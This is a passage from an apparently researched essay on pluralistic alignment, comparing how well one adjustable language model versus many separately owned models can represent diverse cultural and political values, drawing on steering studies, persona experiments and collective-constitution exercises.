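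Market shares also don't show how many assistants each person uses. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) found that 44 per cent of American adults said they had ever used ChatGPT, 24 per cent Gemini, 17 per cent Copilot, 14 per cent Meta AI, 8 per cent Grok and 6 per cent Claude. Only about half of adults use chatbots, according to Pew's *Americans and AI* (2026), so the average user has tried at least two. That user could compare two assistants' advice about assisted dying, but would get a second opinion only if the assistants disagreed.

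## Whether one adjustable model could offer more range than many separate ones

A single assistant could also give more than one opinion about assisted dying if its developer made it adjustable. If that worked well, a few central developers could serve people with very different values, and no community would need its own model.

### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* defines three ways for one model to cover many views. Suppose 60 per cent of a population thinks a doctor may help a patient die and 40 per cent disagrees.

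- Under Overton pluralism, the model presents every reasonable answer, so it sets out both positions. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant share of people would agree with it.
- Under steerable pluralism, the model faithfully adopts the view a user requests, such as that of a Catholic bioethicist.
- Under distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer as often as the population does, so it approves in 60 conversations out of 100.

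Each way of making one model pluralistic has a weakness. If a model presents all the reasonable answers, somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a poor decision can give a fringe view as much prominence as widely held ones. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends checking validity as well as coverage. If people hold five positions on a question and a model lists four, only three of which people hold, it has covered 60 per cent of the real positions, and 75 per cent of its list is valid. Steering a model to represent a community can reduce that community to a stereotype. Distributional pluralism needs a target population, and it is unclear whose opinions a model with users worldwide should match.

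If a single model matched the 60–40 split, its answers would have 0.97 bits of variety, more than those of any number of models that all gave the majority's answer. But a person who asked it once would still get only one view, chosen at random.

Ordinary post-training moves models' answers further from those of human populations. On GlobalOpinionQA, the Jensen–Shannon distance between Llama 2 13B's answers and Americans' answers was 0.37 before post-training and 0.53 after it. The distance between Japanese and American answers was only 0.26. For now, the case for one adjustable model rests mainly on steering.

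### How far steering works

Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave eight models a 24-question survey that measures Hofstede's six cultural dimensions. They gave it first without naming a culture, then with instructions naming China, France, India, Iran, Japan or the United States. They counted a model as strongly aligned with a country if its scores differed from the country's by an average of no more than about 15 points.

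No model aligned strongly with China, although two came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When the instructions named France, all eight models scored closer to the United States than to France. The instructions still reduced the total distance from the six countries for seven of the eight models.

The 15-point standard is demanding because a few answers determine each score. For individualism, the formula is

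35(m₄ − m₁) + 35(m₉ − m₆) + constant

where m₄ is the average answer to question 4, and so on. An error of half a point on one of these questions moves the score by 17.5 points, and a model that was that far off on all six dimensions would miss the standard. But DeepSeek-V3 missed by much more than that. The instructions cut its total distance from China from 314 points to 189, which is still about 32 points per dimension.

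How the request is phrased also matters. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 World Values Survey questions to four models in the languages of 13 countries. The prompt said that the user came from the country, told the model to answer as if it came from there, or asked how someone from there would answer. They measured the improvement as

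gain = d(B, H) − d(R, H)

where B is the model's answer in English with no country named, R is its answer to the new prompt, H is the spread of human answers in that country, and d is a distance from 0 to 1. Dividing the average gain by the average d(B, H) gives the share of the original gap that each prompt closed.

| Model | User states country | Model answers as a local | Model predicts a local's answer |
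|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 16% | 20% |
| Qwen3-235B | −2% | 6% | 11% |

These percentages understate how well steering works, because Wedgwood and colleagues compared a single answer from each model with a whole population. If people split evenly over four ordered options, even the best single answer is a third of the scale away from them on average. The percentages can still be used to compare prompts. For three of the models, the prompts that asked for a prediction worked best, but a model can predict what Jordanians think without adopting their values. Stating the user's country, which is closer to what an ordinary user might do, changed little.

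The models handled large cultural contrasts better than small ones. Prompts naming Jordan, Egypt, India or China brought some of the largest gains, while those naming Britain, Canada or the United States brought little, and asking Qwen to predict answers from those three countries made it less accurate. China can show a large gain here and still do badly in Luther and Brown's study because a gain measures improvement, and a model that starts far from a country's answers has more room to improve. The models adjusted most successfully on religion and had trouble with trust in institutions. A model might therefore distinguish a Jordanian outlook from a British one but struggle to distinguish those of two neighbouring communities.

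Local models did no better at this task. On Arabic questions, the regional model Jais moved slightly away from local opinion when asked to predict it, while all four general models moved closer. India's Airavata roughly matched Claude but did much worse than GPT-5.4 and Gemini. The local models were much smaller, but a community choosing between the available products would still face this gap.

Steering is less reliable when people ask for advice. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave three models ten dilemmas about matters such as arranged marriage and duty to parents. The prompts were in English or the local language, with or without a sentence such as "I am from India". Two other language models scored the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist).

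This design separates the effect of language from the effect of the stated country. When the prompt stated the country in both languages, switching from English to the local language made Claude Sonnet 4.5's advice 0.14 points more collectivist and Gemini 2.5 Flash's 0.14 points more individualist. The switch had no clear effect on GPT-5.4's advice. The country label seemed to matter more than the language, and it moved all three models' advice towards collectivism. A woman in Lucknow who switches to Hindi could therefore get advice that gives her father's claims more or less weight, depending on the assistant.

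Overall, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the local survey answers, and for Nigeria it was 1.85 points more individualist. For Japan it was 0.43 points more collectivist, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to outdated stereotypes. The size of these gaps is uncertain because each comes from comparing a whole reply with a single survey question, which for arranged marriage was a question about divorce. The comparison between languages avoids that problem.

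### Views a model won't adopt

Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, measured the range of political positions that 27 models would argue for. They assigned each model extreme political personas, had it write essays on the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, and calculated how much of the test's two-dimensional map its positions covered. Gemini 2.0 Flash covered 67.5 per cent of the map, while DeepSeek-R1 covered 1.3 per cent. Few models would argue for strongly authoritarian positions or for positions that combined free markets with social liberalism.

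Gemini 2.0 Flash had a wide range, but without a persona it was clearly left-wing and socially liberal. Some of the narrow ranges may also reflect a lack of ability, because a weak model can fail to keep up a persona that its developer would allow.

Even a model that adopts a persona may change only which topics it discusses. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compared book reviews written by models with those written by people. With personas, Gemini 2.5's reviews covered 98 per cent of the topics that people raised, but all the models covered a considerably smaller share of people's opinions on those topics.

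A model can also match an organisation's decisions without following its policy for making them. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested whether models followed the decision-making policies of particular organisations. In one domain, models matched the organisation's decisions about equally well but differed greatly in how closely they followed its policy. A Catholic hospital could therefore approve an assistant after checking familiar cases, and discover only when an unusual patient arrived that the assistant didn't follow the hospital's policy.

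### One model against many

Xu, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models*, compared one adjustable model with 18 separate ones. They asked Llama 3 8B about 13,000 questions, first with no culture specified and then as a member of each of 18 national cultures. They kept the questions where naming the culture changed the model's answer. They then trained one model on all 62,127 examples and 18 others each on a single country's examples.

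The single model averaged 67.3 and the separate models 66.8 on a 100-point measure of agreement with each country's majority answers to the World Values Survey. The original Llama scored 66.2 when told which country to represent and 62.3 when not told, so the instruction accounted for most of the improvement. With a fifth of the training data, the separate models scored slightly higher than the single model.

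One model can evidently store 18 national profiles about as well as 18 separate models can. But every example came from Llama's portrayal of each country, and people from those countries, such as Kenyans and Brazilians, contributed none. The experiment therefore leaves out the judgment of people in the community, which is the main thing separate owners are supposed to supply.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) collected such judgments from about 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four answers to everyday requests, and three of the answers were written to differ in values. For a request from someone struggling with a loss, the answers might offer religious comfort or secular advice.

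People's preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers gave the same requests to 21 leading models and had GPT-4o judge the values in their replies. Nearly all the English replies reflected both secular and self-expression values, compared with only 41 per cent of people's preferences. In Hindi, some models gave more traditional replies.

That uniformity limits what developers can learn from raters, because a rater can't choose an answer that no model offers. On average, a set of four replies from one model included a traditional one only 15 per cent of the time. If every request were alike and each reply were traditional with probability p, then

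1 − (1 − p)⁴ = 0.15

and p would be about 4 per cent. A developer would need about 23 replies for a 60 per cent chance of including a traditional one.

Zhang and colleagues reached 60 per cent with four replies by asking for all four in one prompt and telling the model to make them "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling because each reply makes another of the same kind less likely.

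They then trained models to favour particular values, using three sets of candidate replies. When the replies came from one model or from 21 models sampled in the usual way, the retrained models expressed the target value better than the originals only about half the time, so they had learned almost nothing. When the replies were diverse but came from a single model, the retrained models beat the originals about 70 to 90 per cent of the time. This fits Bhatia and colleagues' finding that preference pairs change a model's stance when the two answers really disagree.

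This is strong evidence that one model can have a wider range than 21 models show by default. It doesn't show that the other 20 are redundant, because none of the three sets combined diverse replies from all 21. The same AI judge chose the preferred replies and graded the results, so the experiment tested whether models could learn a value, but not whether people would recognise that value as their own.

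### Letting the public write the rules

A central developer could also ask the public what its model should value. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known attempt, which Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project ran in 2023. Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to judge which of two answers is better. For the experiment, 1,002 Americans proposed principles and voted on one another's.

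The researchers sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted, then scored each statement s by

GAC(s) = P(agree | group 1, s) × P(agree | group 2, s)

A statement needed a group-aware consensus (GAC) score of about 0.72 to enter the constitution. It would score 0.74 and get in if 86 per cent of each group accepted it, but would score 0.48 and stay out if 95 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of the other did.

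*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticises the process as a kind of majority rule. The formula does give each group a veto, because the product can't exceed either group's level of agreement. But a minority too small to form its own group has no veto, and a veto can only remove a principle. The method selects principles that people agree on, so it leaves out the contested judgments on which their values differ.

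About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's own. The researchers trained two models that differed only in which constitution they used. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, but the balance between conservative and liberal opinions in its answers wasn't measurably different. It matched every political group's opinions slightly less well, probably because it declined more often to give an opinion.

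OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a similar exercise in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive requests. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model applying its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The rankings agreed about 80 per cent of the time, and the disagreements were concentrated in areas such as political and sexual content. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. It also mentioned offering several defaults, each reflecting a different value system, as a more ambitious possibility for later work.

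Developers still have the final say. Anthropic staff led the writing of the January 2026 version of *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), with contributions from outside reviewers and several Claude models.

### The reply for dispersal

A developer that lets its model express a wide range of views can later narrow that range. In Azzopardi and Moshfeghi's test, Meta's coverage of the political map rose from 1.7 per cent with Llama 2 to 50.6 per cent with Llama 4, while Alibaba's fell from 51.8 per cent with an older model to 21.4 per cent with Qwen3. Nobody has shown that Alibaba narrowed the range on purpose, but users who relied on it would still have lost it. A government that wanted to remove a view would also have only a few developers to pressure.

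*Corporations Constituting Intelligence* credits Anthropic with resisting the American government over the military use of Claude, but argues that such decisions shouldn't depend on "the moral fortitude of a single CEO". It proposes relying on legislatures, treaties and democratic publics instead, which would constrain a central owner without adding more owners.

Supporters of dispersal can also point out that most people use a model's default. OpenAI calls defaults "powerful". If one user in 20 asks for a different view and the rest get the default, the effective number of value sets is only 1/(0.95² + 0.05²), or about 1.1. Steering can partly solve this problem, because a business can set the instructions for all its customers. A hospital could write the Catholic position into its assistant once, and no patient would have to ask for it. But this would work only as long as the developer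 allowed it.

The strongest part of the reply concerns the future. Twenty owners with identical models add no value diversity today, but each could decide to differ later. Suppose each has a 5 per cent chance of someday offering an important view that the others exclude. With one owner, the chance that anyone offers it is 5 per cent. With 20 owners who decide independently, it is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

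The calculation depends heavily on the owners' independence. If all 20 build on three companies' base models and can differ only when those companies do, the chance falls to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent. A national law binding all 20 could reduce it to zero.

### What owners need in order to differ later

Someone who rents a model has little protection, because the developer can change or withdraw it. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can keep it, but the copy falls behind newer models. For it to remain a real alternative, its owner needs either a steady supply of good base models or the means to pretrain one. South Korea's planned budget of 4.7 trillion won suggests how much competing at the frontier costs.

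Changing an existing model takes much less computing power. Xu and colleagues trained theirs on a single data-centre chip by adjusting a small set of added parameters. For many communities, data will be the bigger obstacle. Zhang and colleagues also published Community Alignment, a dataset in which 3,603 people in the same five countries made 233,319 comparisons between answers. Participants were paid $28 to $90 an hour, depending on education and country. Bhatia and colleagues changed a model's stance on abortion with roughly 10,000 pairs. If each comparison took five minutes, marking that many pairs at Community Alignment's rates would cost between $23,000 and $75,000.

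Anyone can download the Community Alignment dataset, but it contains no judgments from Kenya or Thailand. Language models wrote the answers that people compared, so if models express a community's views badly, its members would have to write some of the answers themselves.

A community would also need people who can train a model without damaging it. Even Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic helped run, limited the public's constitution to 95 ideas, the number in Anthropic's own, partly to reduce the risk that training would fail. In *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project says it hopes communities will use similar methods to train their own models. A community without this expertise would have to hire experts or rely on a company that has them.

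Communities might need fewer resources if they supplied only part of a system. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier design, Modular Pluralism, in which a general model draws on smaller models trained for particular communities and another model merges their answers. Each community could own and retrain its small model, while the general model supplied most of the ability. But whoever controlled the merging model could still drop a community's view from the final answer.
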